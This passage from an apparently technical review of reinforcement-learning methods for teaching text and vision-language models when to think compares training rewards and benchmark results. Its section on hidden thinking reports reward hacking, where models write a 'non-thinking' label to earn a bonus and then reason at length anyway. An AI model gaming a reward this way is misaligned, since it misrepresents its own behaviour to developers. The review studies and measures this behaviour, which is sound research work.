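A calculation from the loss supports part of that explanation. Let S be the sum of the short responses' advantages in a group. The advantages sum to zero, so the long responses' advantages add up to −S. If p is the probability of the short token, and w_S and w_L are the control-token weights for short and long responses, the log-odds of a short response change in proportion to

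$$S\left[(1-p)\,w_S + p\,w_L\right]$$

The bracket is always positive, so if all responses in a format have the same length, the format with the higher average reward in the group becomes more likely. Length affects only how quickly this happens. With the weights for 500 and 5,000 tokens, the bracket is about 0.0020 when 99% of responses are long, but only 0.0002 when 99% are short. Plain GRPO can therefore move away from mostly long responses about nine times as fast as from mostly short ones. Under DeGRPO the bracket is always 0.001.

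This explains why a swing to short responses is hard to reverse, but not why it begins. Easy questions may start it. Responses to them tend to be shorter, which gives the control tokens in those responses more weight, and a correct answer earns more reward in the short format than in the long one.

With DeGRPO, the share of long responses first rose, because they were more accurate, and then fell as short responses improved. The accuracy of long responses declined in the second half of training. Fang and colleagues attribute the decline to the model using long responses for harder questions, not to weaker reasoning.

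They also tried an α of 0.5, which made the model settle on short responses for some questions much sooner. They warn that such fast updates can assign a question to the long format before the model's short answers to it have had time to improve.

### What Thinkless achieved

The table compares the trained model with the original reasoning model, with accuracy in per cent.

| Benchmark | Questions with thinking | Accuracy, Thinkless | Accuracy, original | Tokens, Thinkless | Tokens, original |
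|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 13.3% | 84.2 | 83.5 | 624 | 1,919 |
| Minerva Algebra | 25.9% | 94.6 | 95.8 | 1,144 | 3,029 |
| MATH-500 | 51.6% | 81.8 | 86.1 | 2,555 | 5,675 |
| AIME 2024 | 100% | 27.3 | 28.0 | 7,099 | 18,063 |

The model used thinking more often on harder benchmarks, but it lost 4.3 points on MATH-500. Some of that loss probably came from the cold start, after which even the long format scored at most 83.6%. On AIME 2024, the model always used thinking, so the choice of format saved nothing. Its long responses had become shorter, as ARM's did on easier questions.

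Fang and colleagues also tested a router that sent questions at random to either a reasoning model or a standard one. On MATH-500, it used thinking for 47.9% of questions and scored 76.1%, well below Thinkless when that model used thinking for a similar share of questions. A separate 7-billion-parameter model used as the router did better than Thinkless on GSM8K, scoring 85.9% while using thinking for 2.4% of questions. On AIME 2024, it scored 16.7% because it sent more than half of the problems to the weaker model.

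*Thinking-Based Non-Thinking* (Gan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) later tested Thinkless on five competition-level benchmarks and found that it skipped thinking on at most 5% of the problems in each. DeGRPO had prevented a collapse to short responses, but on these harder problems the model almost always used the thinking format.

### Forcing samples of both formats

DeGRPO cannot help a format that no longer appears in the samples. Several methods avoid this problem by forcing half of the samples in each group to use each format. In the calculation above, S is proportional to p(1 − p) when the model chooses the format itself, so S shrinks as either format becomes rare. When the split is forced, S depends only on the difference in reward. For a format with a 1% share, forcing the split makes the average update about 25 times as large.

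Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Think Only When You Need with Large Hybrid-Reasoning Models*, used forced halves after a cold start on 1.7 million examples. For each question, the model wrote two thinking and two non-thinking responses. Each response then received two separate rewards:

- The between-format reward is 1 for both responses in the format with the higher average score and 0 for the others. It affects only the control token. Non-thinking gets a head start of 0.2.
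- The within-format reward is 1 for the best response in each format. It affects all tokens.

When a rule scores answers as 0 or 1, each format's average over two responses can only be 0, 0.5 or 1, so a 0.2 head start for non-thinking changes the result only when the two formats tie. This includes questions where all four responses are wrong, so training also pushes the model towards non-thinking on questions it can't yet solve in either format.

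Jiang and colleagues measured how often the model chose the higher-scoring format for a MATH-500 question, counting the shorter format as correct when the scores were close. The 7-billion-parameter model improved from 34.2% after the cold start to 71.9%. The 1.5-billion-parameter model reached only 54.4%, barely above the 50% expected from choosing at random. During training, the larger model used thinking less often and the smaller one more often, which is reasonable if the smaller model needs thinking on more questions.

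*AdaptThink* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) starts from a reasoning model that has never learned to skip thinking. Zhang and colleagues produced non-thinking responses by making the end-of-thinking marker the first token. Without any training, a 7-billion-parameter model was about as accurate this way as with thinking on the three easiest of MATH-500's five difficulty levels. But the model almost never chose this token itself, so plain GRPO had nothing to reinforce. They therefore chose the first token at random, with equal probability of using the end-of-thinking marker or a word that commonly opens a long chain of thought.

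The advantage of a response is its reward minus the original model's average accuracy on that question, plus a bonus δ if the response skips thinking. Training favours non-thinking when accuracy without thinking plus δ exceeds both accuracy with thinking and the original model's accuracy. With the default δ of 0.05, training can therefore favour the shorter, non-thinking response even if it lowers accuracy on a question by up to 5 percentage points.

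The loss also includes an importance weight, the response's probability under the current model divided by its probability under the coin-flip rule. If the model would choose non-thinking 1% of the time, the weight is 0.01/0.5, or 0.02. On average, this cancels the speedup from forced sampling, though non-thinking responses still appear reliably in the samples. The loss as written therefore does not fully explain how non-thinking became common within 150 to 300 updates.

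The 7-billion-parameter model ended up skipping thinking on 99.6% of GSM8K questions, 76.6% of MATH-500 questions and 6.3% of AIME 2024 questions. Accuracy rose by 1.8 to 3.1 points on each benchmark, and responses became 40% shorter on average. Some of the accuracy gain may come from fewer responses reaching the length limit, since Zhang and colleagues report that a model trained with plain GRPO also learned to avoid overlong responses.

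They varied δ with the smaller, 1.5-billion-parameter model:

| δ | Non-thinking, GSM8K | Non-thinking, MATH-500 | Non-thinking, AIME 2024 | Average change in accuracy | Average change in length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70.4% | 50.0% | 0.2% | +5.5 points | −33% |
| 0.05 | 86.9% | 76.8% | 40.4% | +2.4 points | −53% |
| 0.1 | 91.7% | 90.4% | 83.5% | −0.5 points | −65% |

In the δ = 0 row, where the model got no bonus for skipping thinking, it still used both formats, and its accuracy improved the most. Forced sampling with a plain verifiable reward was therefore enough to introduce a second format and keep both in use without collapsing to one. At the other extreme, a bonus of 0.1 made the model skip thinking on most AIME problems, where thinking is most useful.

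### Training only the first token

Once a model can write both formats well, it may need to learn only which token to write first. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *Efficiently Learning To Reason or Not to Reason* with Root-token Policy Optimization (RPO). After a cold start that trains the model on its own correct responses, RPO samples eight long and eight short responses per question but updates only the probability of the opening token. They estimate that, for an 8-billion-parameter model, training takes about 2% of the computation that *AdaptThink* needs.

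Each response's reward is the number of correct responses among the eight in its format. RPO multiplies the reward for short responses by 1 + 1/16 to favour them slightly. It then standardises the rewards separately for each format across all questions in the batch. This cancels the preference, because multiplying all short rewards by the same factor does not change their standardised values.

Separate standardisation also removes any constant difference between the formats. Suppose short responses succeed 2, 4 and 6 times out of 8 on three questions, and long responses succeed 4, 6 and 8 times. The two formats then get the same advantages on each question, even though long responses succeed more often on all three.

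This may be one reason why RPO lowers accuracy so much. With Qwen3-8B, average accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks was 78.6% when the original model always used thinking, 63.8% after the cold start and 62.0% after RPO. The model used thinking on 57.3% of questions after the cold start and 44.8% after RPO. Most of the accuracy loss came from the cold start, which taught the model to use the short format but not when to use it.

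Comparing the trained model with random choice shows how well it matches formats to questions. The random column is the original model's average accuracy across the formats, weighted by how often the RPO model uses each one. Accuracies are in per cent.

| Benchmark | Share of thinking, RPO | Always short | Always thinking | Random choice | RPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 25.0% | 84.1 | 96.6 | 87.2 | 90.5 |
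| AIME 2024 | 56.4% | 25.4 | 74.4 | 53.0 | 52.9 |
| AIME 2025 | 53.1% | 20.8 | 64.8 | 44.2 | 42.5 |

RPO beats random choice on MATH-500 but not on AIME. Post-training lowered the accuracy of each format by about 1 point on average, so the comparison slightly understates how well the model chooses. Still, the model kept using both formats regularly on AIME, with no clear benefit from choosing between them.

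Kim and colleagues also analysed a smaller model's routing errors on MATH-500. They list 77 cases where it chose thinking but a short response would have been right, 4 of the opposite kind, and none where both formats failed. These figures are not credible. The first two equal the total numbers of wrong answers in each format, which implies that always choosing the right format would have solved all 500 problems.

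At equal compute, RPO looks better. A smaller model trained on all tokens with the same compute as RPO scored 80.8% on MATH-500 and used thinking on 90.2% of questions, while one RPO checkpoint scored 80.4% and used thinking on 43.4%. RPO can therefore change how often a model thinks with little compute, but *AdaptThink* reached higher accuracy using much more.

### Do near-even shares show good routing?

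A developer can also reward a model directly for keeping its formats balanced. In *Learning When to Think*, Kassenaar, Yang and François-Lavet (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model, without a supervised cold start, to begin each response with NoThink, Short or Long. For the first 45 of 90 updates, they forced two of the eight responses in each group into each format and let the model choose the format of the other two.

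A correct NoThink response earned up to 1.3, a correct Short response up to 1.2, and a correct Long response 1.0. The NoThink and Short rewards fell with every token, so NoThink earned the most up to about 800 tokens, and Short earned the most from there to about 3,000. A NoThink answer counted as wrong if it came after 1,024 tokens, and a Short answer after 3,000.

The balance term changes each advantage according to the format's share f among the responses whose format the model chose freely:

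$$A \leftarrow A + \beta_{\text{bal}}\left(\tfrac{1}{3} - f\right)$$

The coefficient was 1, so a format with a 10% share gets +0.23 and one with a 60% share gets −0.27. The term raises the advantage only for correct responses and lowers it only for wrong ones, whereas Ada-GRPO's factor can also lower the advantage of a correct answer. Wrong Long responses are exempt from the decrease so that the model isn't discouraged from using Long on hard problems.

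Kassenaar and colleagues write that the term still works when all responses in a group use the same format. With these exceptions, however, it does nothing when every response is Long, because the correct ones get no decrease and the wrong ones are exempt. Short formats can recover only if the model still samples them.

After 90 updates, the shares of NoThink, Short and Long were about 20%, 32% and 47%. The entropy of these shares is 1.04, close to the maximum of 1.10 for three equal shares. Entropy does not measure how well the model routes questions to formats by difficulty, because a model that picked formats uniformly at random would also reach the maximum.

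The split could also be a product of the balance term. To test this, Kassenaar and colleagues reduced the term's coefficient to zero between updates 60 and 85, and removed the differences in reward between the formats from update 60. But only five updates remained after the coefficient reached zero. That is too few to show that the split is stable, since plain GRPO took about ten steps to collapse in the ARM experiment. They also credit the balance term with maintaining the split in this last phase, which is hard to reconcile with the schedule.

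The model's use of the formats is better evidence of routing. On MATH-500, it used NoThink steadily less and Long more as the difficulty level rose, although it had never seen the difficulty labels. A comparison with models trained on a single format also suggests that its choices were useful. Those models scored 66.8% with NoThink, 72.7% with Short and 80.2% with Long. Mixing them at random in the ratio 20:32:47 would score about 75%, while the three-format model scored 78.2% with slightly fewer tokens than the mixture would use. This comparison is approximate, because the ratio comes from training problems and the single-format models had separate training runs.

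The model's choices about whether to think were worse on some benchmarks than on others. On GSM8K, it used 76% fewer tokens than the original model, but its accuracy fell from 83.1% to 78.1%.

A balance term does not always prevent collapse. In an earlier experiment, Kassenaar and colleagues trained a model with two formats on Countdown number puzzles. The model collapsed to one format within 30 to 50 updates in every configuration, even with a larger balance coefficient. Correct solutions took about 300 tokens at both difficulty levels, and more tokens did not make failed attempts succeed, so neither format was better on any of the problems. A stable mix seems to require questions that suit different formats, as in ARM and in Krishnamurthy and colleagues' arithmetic problems.

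### Thinking inside "non-thinking" responses

In the Countdown experiment, responses labelled Short were as long as those labelled Long, at about 1,000 tokens. The model had learned to write the label without changing the length of its response. This is a form of reward hacking, in which a model earns reward in a way its developers did not intend. A higher reward for correct non-thinking answers encourages it, because the model can earn the bonus with its first token and then reason at length anyway.

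Gan and colleagues found an extreme case in AutoThink, another method for training hybrid models. After its first stage of training, "non-thinking" responses to AIME 2024 problems were almost as long as thinking responses, averaging 10,845 tokens compared with 11,976. Non-thinking responses from the default 1.5-billion-parameter *AdaptThink* model averaged 4,076 tokens. Thinkless used the non-thinking format on three of the five benchmarks, where these responses averaged 402 tokens. It had learned a clearly separate short format from its large cold start.

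Zhang and colleagues looked for hidden thinking in *AdaptThink* by searching non-thinking responses for words such as "wait" and "alternatively". The share of responses containing such words went from 8.2% before training to 7.9% after for the smaller model, and from 0.9% to 4.2% for the larger one. Their test questions included the easier GSM8K and MATH-500, which may explain why the problem looked smaller. The search misses reasoning that doesn't use these words, so response length is a useful second check.

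Hidden thinking can increase late in training. Gan and colleagues gave correct non-thinking answers a reward of 2 and correct thinking answers a reward of 1, with no limit on length. Words associated with thinking appeared in 3.9% of non-thinking responses after 100 updates, 17.9% after 300 and 94.2% after 500. Counting only the opening tokens would not have revealed this change, because they still indicated two formats.

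They limit the length of non-thinking responses separately for each question. A thinking response ends with a written solution after the reasoning, and this solution should be about as long as a genuine non-thinking answer. The limit is twice the average length of these solutions, and a non-thinking response that exceeds it gets a reward of −2, even if it is correct. With this rule, 5.1% of non-thinking responses contained the telltale words after 500 updates.

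Average accuracy on the five competition-level benchmarks rose from 37.0% to 41.0%, and token use fell by 54%. The model skipped thinking on only 1.7% of AIME 2024 problems, while the default *AdaptThink* model nominally skipped it on 44.2%. A larger non-thinking share can therefore come from mislabelled responses, so a test for format collapse has to check that responses match their format labels.

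### Length penalties that lead to very short, wrong answers

Rewarding brevity throughout the response, instead of at the first token, avoids the problem of false labels but can cause a different collapse. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes*, trained Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO and a bonus for short correct answers. Some runs also applied a length-dependent penalty of strength β to wrong answers. Before training, the model scored 88.8% on MATH-500 with an average of 5,553 tokens. After 1,200 updates, the results were:

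| Penalty on wrong answers, β | Accuracy | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0, first run | 84.4% | 2,255 |
| 0, second run | 59.6% | 591 |
| 0.01 | 65.8% | 901 |
| 0.05 | 61.8% | 991 |
| 0.10 | 66.2% | 1,453 |

Lee and colleagues conclude that length penalties on wrong answers make collapse inevitable, because training keeps shortening the reasoning in failed attempts. The evidence for this is weak. All three runs with the penalty collapsed, but so did one of the two without it. Their explanation also requires longer wrong answers to receive less reward, but under the reward formula given for these runs they receive more.

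Dividing by the standard deviation is a more convincing part of the explanation. When every answer in a group is correct, the division turns even tiny differences in the brevity bonus into full-sized advantages, as with Ada-GRPO's factor. In a group of 16, these advantages can't exceed √15, or about 3.9, although Lee and colleagues describe them as growing without limit. Even with that limit, a small bonus can dominate training on easy questions, where correctness no longer provides a signal. Thinkless and the three-format model avoid this by leaving out the division.

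Lee and colleagues' remedy is an adjustable brevity bonus. Only correct answers receive it, and its size depends on how their length compares with the recent average for correct answers. The bonus shrinks when accuracy falls. They report 62% fewer tokens on MATH-500, with accuracy close to the original model's.

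## Vision-language models: keeping several ways of reasoning about images

In most of the text-only experiments, a long chain of thought was at least as accurate as the short formats, which used fewer tokens. With images, the longer format can be much less accurate, so a model that loses its other formats may also lose accuracy. Four training methods are designed to prevent this in vision-language models, which take images as well as text. ARM2 multiplies the reward of correct answers in rare formats, FS-GRPO adds a bonus for rarity, AdaGRPO forces half of the samples into each format, and MUPO trains clusters of similar responses separately.

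### Formats for images, and why their accuracy varies

A model can answer a question about an image directly, or it can first reason in words. It can also use grounded reasoning, giving the corner coordinates of a box around each object it mentions, such as "bus [40, 60, 310, 220]". Some systems also crop or enlarge the region in the box. A model can also write a program. In *ARM2*'s example, the model copies what it has read in the image into the code, and the program does not open the image, so running the code cannot correct a misreading.

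A text-only mathematics problem contains all the facts the model needs, and the formats differ mainly in how much working they show. With an image, the model also has to extract the relevant facts, and some formats help with this more than others. Grounded reasoning keeps the model's attention on particular objects, but angles and lengths are hard to mark with bounding boxes. Text reasoning suits abstract problems, but it can drift away from what the image shows.

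*Mixture-of-Visual-Thoughts* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compared the formats by forcing one trained model to use each in turn. On V\*, a test of finding small details in large images, the model scored 76.4% with grounded reasoning and 58.6% with text reasoning. On MathVista, a set of mathematical questions about images, text reasoning scored higher, at 68.1% to 66.1%. In ARM, no other format beat long chain of thought by such a margin. Even on CommonsenseQA, long chain of thought was within half a point of the best format.

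Training on one kind of visual task also favours one style of reasoning. In *Vero*, Sarch, Cai and colleagues (2026) divided visual questions into six categories and found that skills learned on one transferred poorly to the others. Science and mathematics questions led models to backtrack more often, while questions about locating objects led them to examine their own reasoning less and search the image in a more directed way.

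### ARM2: rarity scaling with a length penalty

ARM2 extends ARM's four formats to images and adds a fifth, code that a Python interpreter runs. It starts from Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The cold start used about 15,100 questions with solutions in the different formats, and roughly 4,000 of the questions included images. After this stage, the model relied heavily on direct answers for every kind of task. Reinforcement learning then used 23,200 questions, 10,000 of them with images, with eight responses per question.

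The reward multiplies ARM's rarity factor G/F by a factor for length:

$$r'' = r \cdot \frac{G}{F} \cdot \exp\left(-\lambda\,\frac{l-l_{\min}}{l_{\max}-l_{\min}}\right)$$

Here r is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, l is the response length, and l_min and l_max are the shortest and longest lengths in the group. The penalty depends on relative length within the group, so with λ at 0.5, the longest response keeps 61% of its reward even if it is only a few tokens longer than the shortest.

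Without the rarity factor, a long format would need to be 1.65 times as accurate as a short one to earn the same reward, which is impossible once the short format is right more than 61% of the time. With the factor, the balance rule from the ARM section still applies, except that each format's share is proportional to its accuracy times its length factor. If the shortest and longest formats are both always right, the balance is 62% for the shortest and 38% for the longest.

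An ablation that removed the rarity factor but kept the length penalty supports this. Responses became extremely short, and accuracy fell on almost every benchmark, including from 37.6% to 26.8% on the diagram problems of Geometry3K. Only the rarity factor changed, so this is good evidence that it protected longer responses. ARM left open whether a reward for brevity could preserve several formats by itself, and in this experiment it could not, at least at the strength tested.

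ARM2's decay schedule has a flaw as printed. With w falling from 1 to 0 during training, the final reward is

$$\tilde r = 1 + w\,(r''-1)$$

A wrong answer's reward therefore rises from 0 to 0.5 halfway through training and to 1 at the end. All wrong answers receive the same amount, so the increase doesn't favour those in rare formats. The formula multiplies every reward in the group by w and adds the same constant, and GRPO's normalisation cancels both operations. If the code follows the formula, the rarity factor stays at full strength until the last step, when all rewards become equal. ARM's own decay does change the advantages in mixed groups, because it leaves wrong answers at 0.

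The table gives average accuracy in per cent and average tokens per answer, for six benchmarks related to the training data and six others.

| Model | Accuracy, related | Tokens, related | Accuracy, other | Tokens, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 44.2 | 422 | 49.2 | 318 |
| After cold start | 38.9 | 88 | 49.5 | 89 |
| GRPO | 51.8 | 1,392 | 57.1 | 1,534 |
| Ada-GRPO | 50.0 | 754 | 56.1 | 556 |
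| ARM2 | 51.2 | 394 | 57.1 | 354 |

Plain GRPO moved the model from mostly direct answers to mostly long chains of thought. ARM2 used over 70% fewer tokens than GRPO and had almost the same average accuracy, though it was 3.9 points behind on GSM8K and 3.4 behind on MATH-500. The cold start had cut the model's MATH-500 score from 60.8% to 24.4%. Reinforcement learning then raised it to 56.4% with GRPO and 53.0% with ARM2, both still below the original score.

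Running the code in an interpreter made the model write code more often. On MATH-500, code made up 52.6% of responses with the interpreter and 22.8% without it, and the accuracy of code responses was 47.7% with it and 38.6% without. On MMMU, a set of college-level questions with images, the interpreter nearly doubled the share of code, from 21.9% to 42.0%, but raised the accuracy of code responses by only 0.4 points. Higher accuracy cannot explain the increase on MMMU, but shorter responses might, since the model no longer has to work out the program's result in text.

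### FS-GRPO: a bonus added for rarity

*Learning Adaptive Reasoning Paths for Efficient Visual Reasoning* presents AVR, a model with three response formats. It can answer directly, describe the relevant parts of the image and then answer, or describe them, reason, and then answer. AVR starts from Qwen3-VL-Instruct models with 2, 4 and 8 billion parameters.

The cold start used 11,000 examples, and the developers tested each one to choose its format. They used the description format if a model could answer from a written description without seeing the image, the direct format if a model could answer at once, and the full format for the rest. After this stage, the mix of formats was nearly the same for every type of task.

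Reinforcement learning used 44,000 questions, eight responses per question and this reward:

$$r = s_L\left[r_{\text{format}} + d(t)\left(1-\frac{F}{G}\right)\right]$$

The format reward is 1 + f for a correct answer and −f for a wrong one, where f is 0 for the full format, 0.3 for the description format and 0.5 for a direct answer. The weight d(t) falls from 1 to 0 along a cosine curve. The factor s_L is 1 for responses of up to 300 tokens. For longer responses, it is 300 divided by the length in tokens.

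Under this reward, a wrong answer can earn credit for being in a rare format. If only one of eight responses uses the full format and it is wrong, it earns 0.875 at the start of training. A correct answer of up to 300 tokens always earns at least 1, but a correct full-format answer of 600 tokens earns only 0.56 when seven of the eight responses use that format.

The collapse to direct answers mentioned in the ARM section occurred when the developers trained the smallest model without the rarity bonus. This ablation is the most direct evidence from the four systems because it changed only the bonus and tracked each format's share.

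Apart from the rarity bonus, FS-GRPO's reward favors short formats, and the bonus counteracted that bias. The bias can explain the ablation's result, so the ablation doesn't show that plain GRPO would have collapsed in the same way. Without the bonus, a direct answer with accuracy a earns 2a − 0.5 on average, while a short full-format answer earns its accuracy. A direct answer that is right more than 75% of the time therefore earns more than a full-format answer that is always right.

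With the bonus, the 4-billion-parameter model used different formats for different tasks. The table gives the shares of the three formats, then their accuracies, in per cent. OCRBench tests how well a model reads text in images.

| Benchmark | Share, direct | Share, description | Share, full | Accuracy, direct | Accuracy, description | Accuracy, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OCRBench | 29.4 | 47.5 | 23.1 | 86.2 | 90.3 | 75.2 |
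| MathVista | 5.9 | 15.8 | 78.3 | 35.4 | 42.6 | 43.7 |
| MMMU | 12.0 | 33.7 | 54.3 | 55.6 | 59.2 | 61.1 |

The developers suggest that unnecessary reasoning caused errors on OCRBench. The accuracies do not prove this, because the model chose the format for each question and may have used the full format for harder questions.

On OCRBench, AVR scored 85.6% with an average response of 59 tokens, while the separate "thinking" version of Qwen3-VL-4B scored 81.3% with 477 tokens. Most of that gain comes from starting with the Instruct model, which already scored 84.8% with 45 tokens. On MathVista, AVR scored 43.1%, compared with 37.9% for the Instruct model and 45.8% for the thinking model, and used 72% fewer tokens than the thinking model.

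Hidden reasoning was less of a problem than in the hybrid text models. Of the 1,000 responses the developers inspected, 4.3% mixed the stages, for example by reasoning inside the description.

### Multiplying the reward or adding a bonus

The following example shows how differently the two kinds of rarity reward score mistakes. Suppose that at the start of training, a group contains eight responses, all under 300 tokens. Seven are direct answers, four of them correct, and the eighth uses the full format. The table gives the advantages from ARM2's rarity factor alone, without its length penalty, and from the complete FS-GRPO reward.

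| Response | Multiplied reward | FS-GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| *If the full-format answer is wrong:* | | |
| Direct, correct (4) | +1.00 | +0.91 |
| Direct, wrong (3) | −1.00 | −1.25 |
| Full format, wrong (1) | −1.00 | +0.10 |
| *If the full-format answer is correct:* | | |
| Direct, correct (4) | −0.17 | +0.72 |
| Direct, wrong (3) | −0.63 | −1.29 |
| Full format, correct (1) | +2.59 | +0.97 |

FS-GRPO makes the rare response more likely even when it is wrong. The multiplied reward treats a wrong rare response like any other mistake, but it gives a correct one a very large advantage and makes correct direct answers less likely.

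The two rewards also balance the formats differently. With the multiplied reward, the shares balance in proportion to accuracy. With an added bonus of 1 minus the share, they balance when accuracy plus bonus is equal for every format still in use. The next table compares two formats at full bonus strength, without length penalties or fixed format preferences. In the last column, only correct answers can receive the bonus.

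| Accuracies | Multiplied reward | Added bonus | Bonus for correct answers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% and 60% | 60 : 40 | 65 : 35 | 80 : 20 |
| 90% and 0% | 100 : 0 | 95 : 5 | 100 : 0 |
| 50% and 0% | 100 : 0 | 75 : 25 | 100 : 0 |

With the unconditional bonus, a format that never gives a correct answer can keep a quarter of the responses if the only other format is correct half the time. This could be useful early in training, when the model may need practice with a format before it succeeds. FS-GRPO's decay limits the harm. In this example, the failing format would lose its balanced share halfway through training.

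An added bonus is also bounded, so it cannot always protect a successful format. In FS-GRPO, the direct format's bonus of 0.5 and the description format's bonus of 0.3 compete with the rarity bonus. At the start of training, the shares on questions that all three formats answer correctly balance at about 57% direct, 37% description and 7% full. After 30% of training, the full format's balanced share is zero. Those questions don't need the full format, but the same parameters also control its use on harder ones.

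Published scores are not enough to tell which approach is better. AVR's 4-billion-parameter model scored 59.8% on MMMU and ARM2's 7-billion-parameter model scored 50.4%, but AVR started from a newer model family and used different training data.

### Mixture-of-Visual-Thoughts: comparing two halves

Li and colleagues train Qwen2.5-VL models with 3 and 7 billion parameters to use two formats, text reasoning and grounded reasoning, each with its own opening marker. Their algorithm, AdaGRPO, forces half of the responses into each format, as several hybrid text models do, and uses no rarity reward. The cold start used 329,000 examples, split equally between the two formats. Reinforcement learning used 55,000 questions, beginning with object counting and simple geometry, and sampled four responses in each format per question.

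The opening marker receives its own advantage, which depends on how the two halves of the group compare:

$$A_{\text{ground}} = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_g-\mu_t}{\sqrt{\sigma_g^2+\sigma_t^2}}\right),\qquad A_{\text{text}} = 1-A_{\text{ground}}$$

Here μ and σ² are the mean and variance of the rewards in each half, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The result estimates the probability that a random grounded response gets a higher reward than a random text response. If three of four text responses and one of four grounded responses are correct, the text marker gets about 0.79 and the grounded marker 0.21. All other tokens receive ordinary GRPO advantages. A wrong answer in the better half therefore still gets credit for its marker, based on the format's success on the question and not its rarity.

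Both marker advantages are positive, but the two probabilities must add up to one, so they cannot both keep rising. If p is the current probability of the grounded marker and both halves have similar lengths, the net push on its log-odds is proportional to A_ground − p. The push stops when the probability of using a format equals its estimated probability of winning. Two equally good formats would therefore settle at 50% each, even from an uneven start.

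The table shows how often the 3-billion-parameter model used grounded reasoning before and after reinforcement learning, and its final accuracy, all in per cent. WeMath contains mathematics problems, MMStar contains a broad mix of questions, and SpatialScore contains questions on spatial relations. POPE tests whether a model reports objects that are not in the image.

| Benchmark | Grounded, before | Grounded, after | Accuracy, text only | Accuracy, grounded only | Accuracy, own choice |
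|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MathVista | 31 | 2 | 68.1 | 66.1 | 69.8 |
| WeMath | 78 | 0 | 32.6 | 32.1 | 33.8 |
| MMStar | 90 | 51 | 58.5 | 56.3 | 59.3 |
| SpatialScore | 96 | 59 | 17.7 | 18.5 | 18.9 |
| V\* | 98 | 99 | 58.6 | 76.4 | 77.1 |
| POPE | 94 | 100 | 84.6 | 88.2 | 88.2 |

The model learned to use text for mathematics and grounding for finding objects. The two formats were almost equally accurate on mathematics, so the shares there are more extreme than the balance calculation suggests. Decoding may explain this, since a format with a 45% probability on every question would show a share of zero if the evaluation always took the most probable marker.

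Choosing between formats cannot explain all of the accuracy gains. On WeMath, the model always chose text, yet it scored 1.2 points more than when forced to use text. Sampling noise could explain this difference, or it could arise because the evaluation restarts a response in the other format if it reaches 8,192 tokens without an answer. The benefit of choosing is clearest on V\* and POPE, where a model limited to text would score 18.5 and 3.6 points lower.

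Li and colleagues also calculated how often at least one format gave the right answer. This averaged 56.8% over eight benchmarks, compared with 50.8% accuracy when the model chose the format itself. They treat 56.8% as the upper bound for format selection, but it is based on two attempts at every question, so part of the gap would remain even if the model always picked the format more likely to succeed.

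On MMStar, the model used grounding for 92% of questions about natural images, 8% of those about documents and none of those about geometry figures. It may have based these choices mostly on the wording of the question. When it produced the marker, about 97% of its attention went to text and the rest to the image, although attention weights are a rough guide to what influences a decision.

In ablations that remove one component at a time, the complete method averaged 50.8%, forced halves without the separate marker advantage averaged 50.3%, and plain GRPO averaged 49.6%. These differences are small. Plain GRPO also strengthened the cold-started model's preference for grounded reasoning. The experiments test forced sampling and credit for the marker, so they provide no evidence about rarity rewards.

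The final mix of formats depended only partly on the cold-start data. When that data contained three times as much grounded as text reasoning, the grounded share on MathVista fell from 52% to 6% during reinforcement learning. With the opposite ratio, it fell from 21% to 1%. On MMStar, the final shares still differed, at 64% and 43% respectively.

Li and colleagues also tried to teach the choice of format with supervised fine-tuning alone. They sampled eight responses per format for each question and trained the model on the more successful format. The resulting model used grounding for 86% of MathVista questions and averaged 47.2%, slightly less than after the original cold start.

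### All Roads Lead to Rome: strategies without markers

The three previous systems rely on markers to identify formats, but a model can also use different strategies within one format. To estimate the height of a building, for example, it can add up the floors or compare the building with a nearby telegraph pole. In *All Roads Lead to Rome*, Tian, Zou and colleagues (2026) try to preserve such strategies without labelling them.

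During GRPO training of Qwen2.5-VL models, the average distance between responses to the same question fell sharply in the first 20 steps. This distance was computed with an embedding model, which turns text into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning. The distance can also depend on wording, so the fall doesn't show how many strategies disappeared.

Their alternative, Multi-Group Policy Optimization (MUPO), needs no cold start with several formats. It samples 15 responses per question and divides them by similarity into three clusters of at least three responses each. It computes GRPO's advantages separately within each cluster and multiplies the average loss of a cluster of n responses by 15/(3n). Each response in a cluster of three therefore counts nine times as much as one in a cluster of nine.

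The reward includes a bonus for distance from the other clusters:

$$R = R_{\text{acc}} + R_{\text{fmt}} + \lambda\,\mathbf{1}[R_{\text{acc}}=1]\,R_{\text{div}}$$

R_acc rewards a correct answer, R_fmt checks the layout, and R_div is the response's average distance from responses in the other clusters. The weight λ falls from 0.4 to 0.1 during training. Only correct answers can receive the R_div bonus.

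Clustering can also keep wrong answers from becoming less likely. If every response in a cluster is wrong and has the same layout reward, all their advantages are zero, whereas GRPO over all 15 responses would make them less likely if any other response were correct. More generally, the advantages in each cluster sum to zero, so if all its responses begin with the same tokens, and those tokens determine the strategy, the strategy receives no net push. MUPO removes much of the pressure that makes a common strategy more common, but it also weakens the pressure to replace a failing strategy with a better one. The clustering step always produces three clusters, even when all 15 responses use the same strategy.

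The 7-billion-parameter models had these average scores, in per cent, on six mathematics benchmarks. Vision-R1 is an existing model trained with reinforcement learning.

| Model | Accuracy, one answer | At least one of four correct |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, untrained | 40.1 | 56.5 |
| Vision-R1 | 49.1 | 52.8 |
| MUPO | 51.6 | 58.8 |

MUPO improved accuracy on single attempts without the usual loss over repeated attempts. However, with four attempts, the untrained model was still ahead on two of the six benchmarks, MathVision and WeMath. The comparison with Vision-R1 is weak evidence for the algorithm, because the two models were also trained on different data.

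A more controlled test varied the number of clusters. Average accuracy on five benchmarks was 51.9% with one cluster, where the method is equivalent to GRPO, and 55.4% with three. But moving from one cluster to three introduces separate advantages, cluster weights and the diversity bonus together, so it is unclear which of them helped. Tian and colleagues also varied the bonus weight alone. Accuracy was highest at the default values and fell with higher or lower weights. This suggests that the bonus contributes to accuracy, but does not show that it keeps more strategies in use.

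## Tasks with several right answers: dividing reward by frequency

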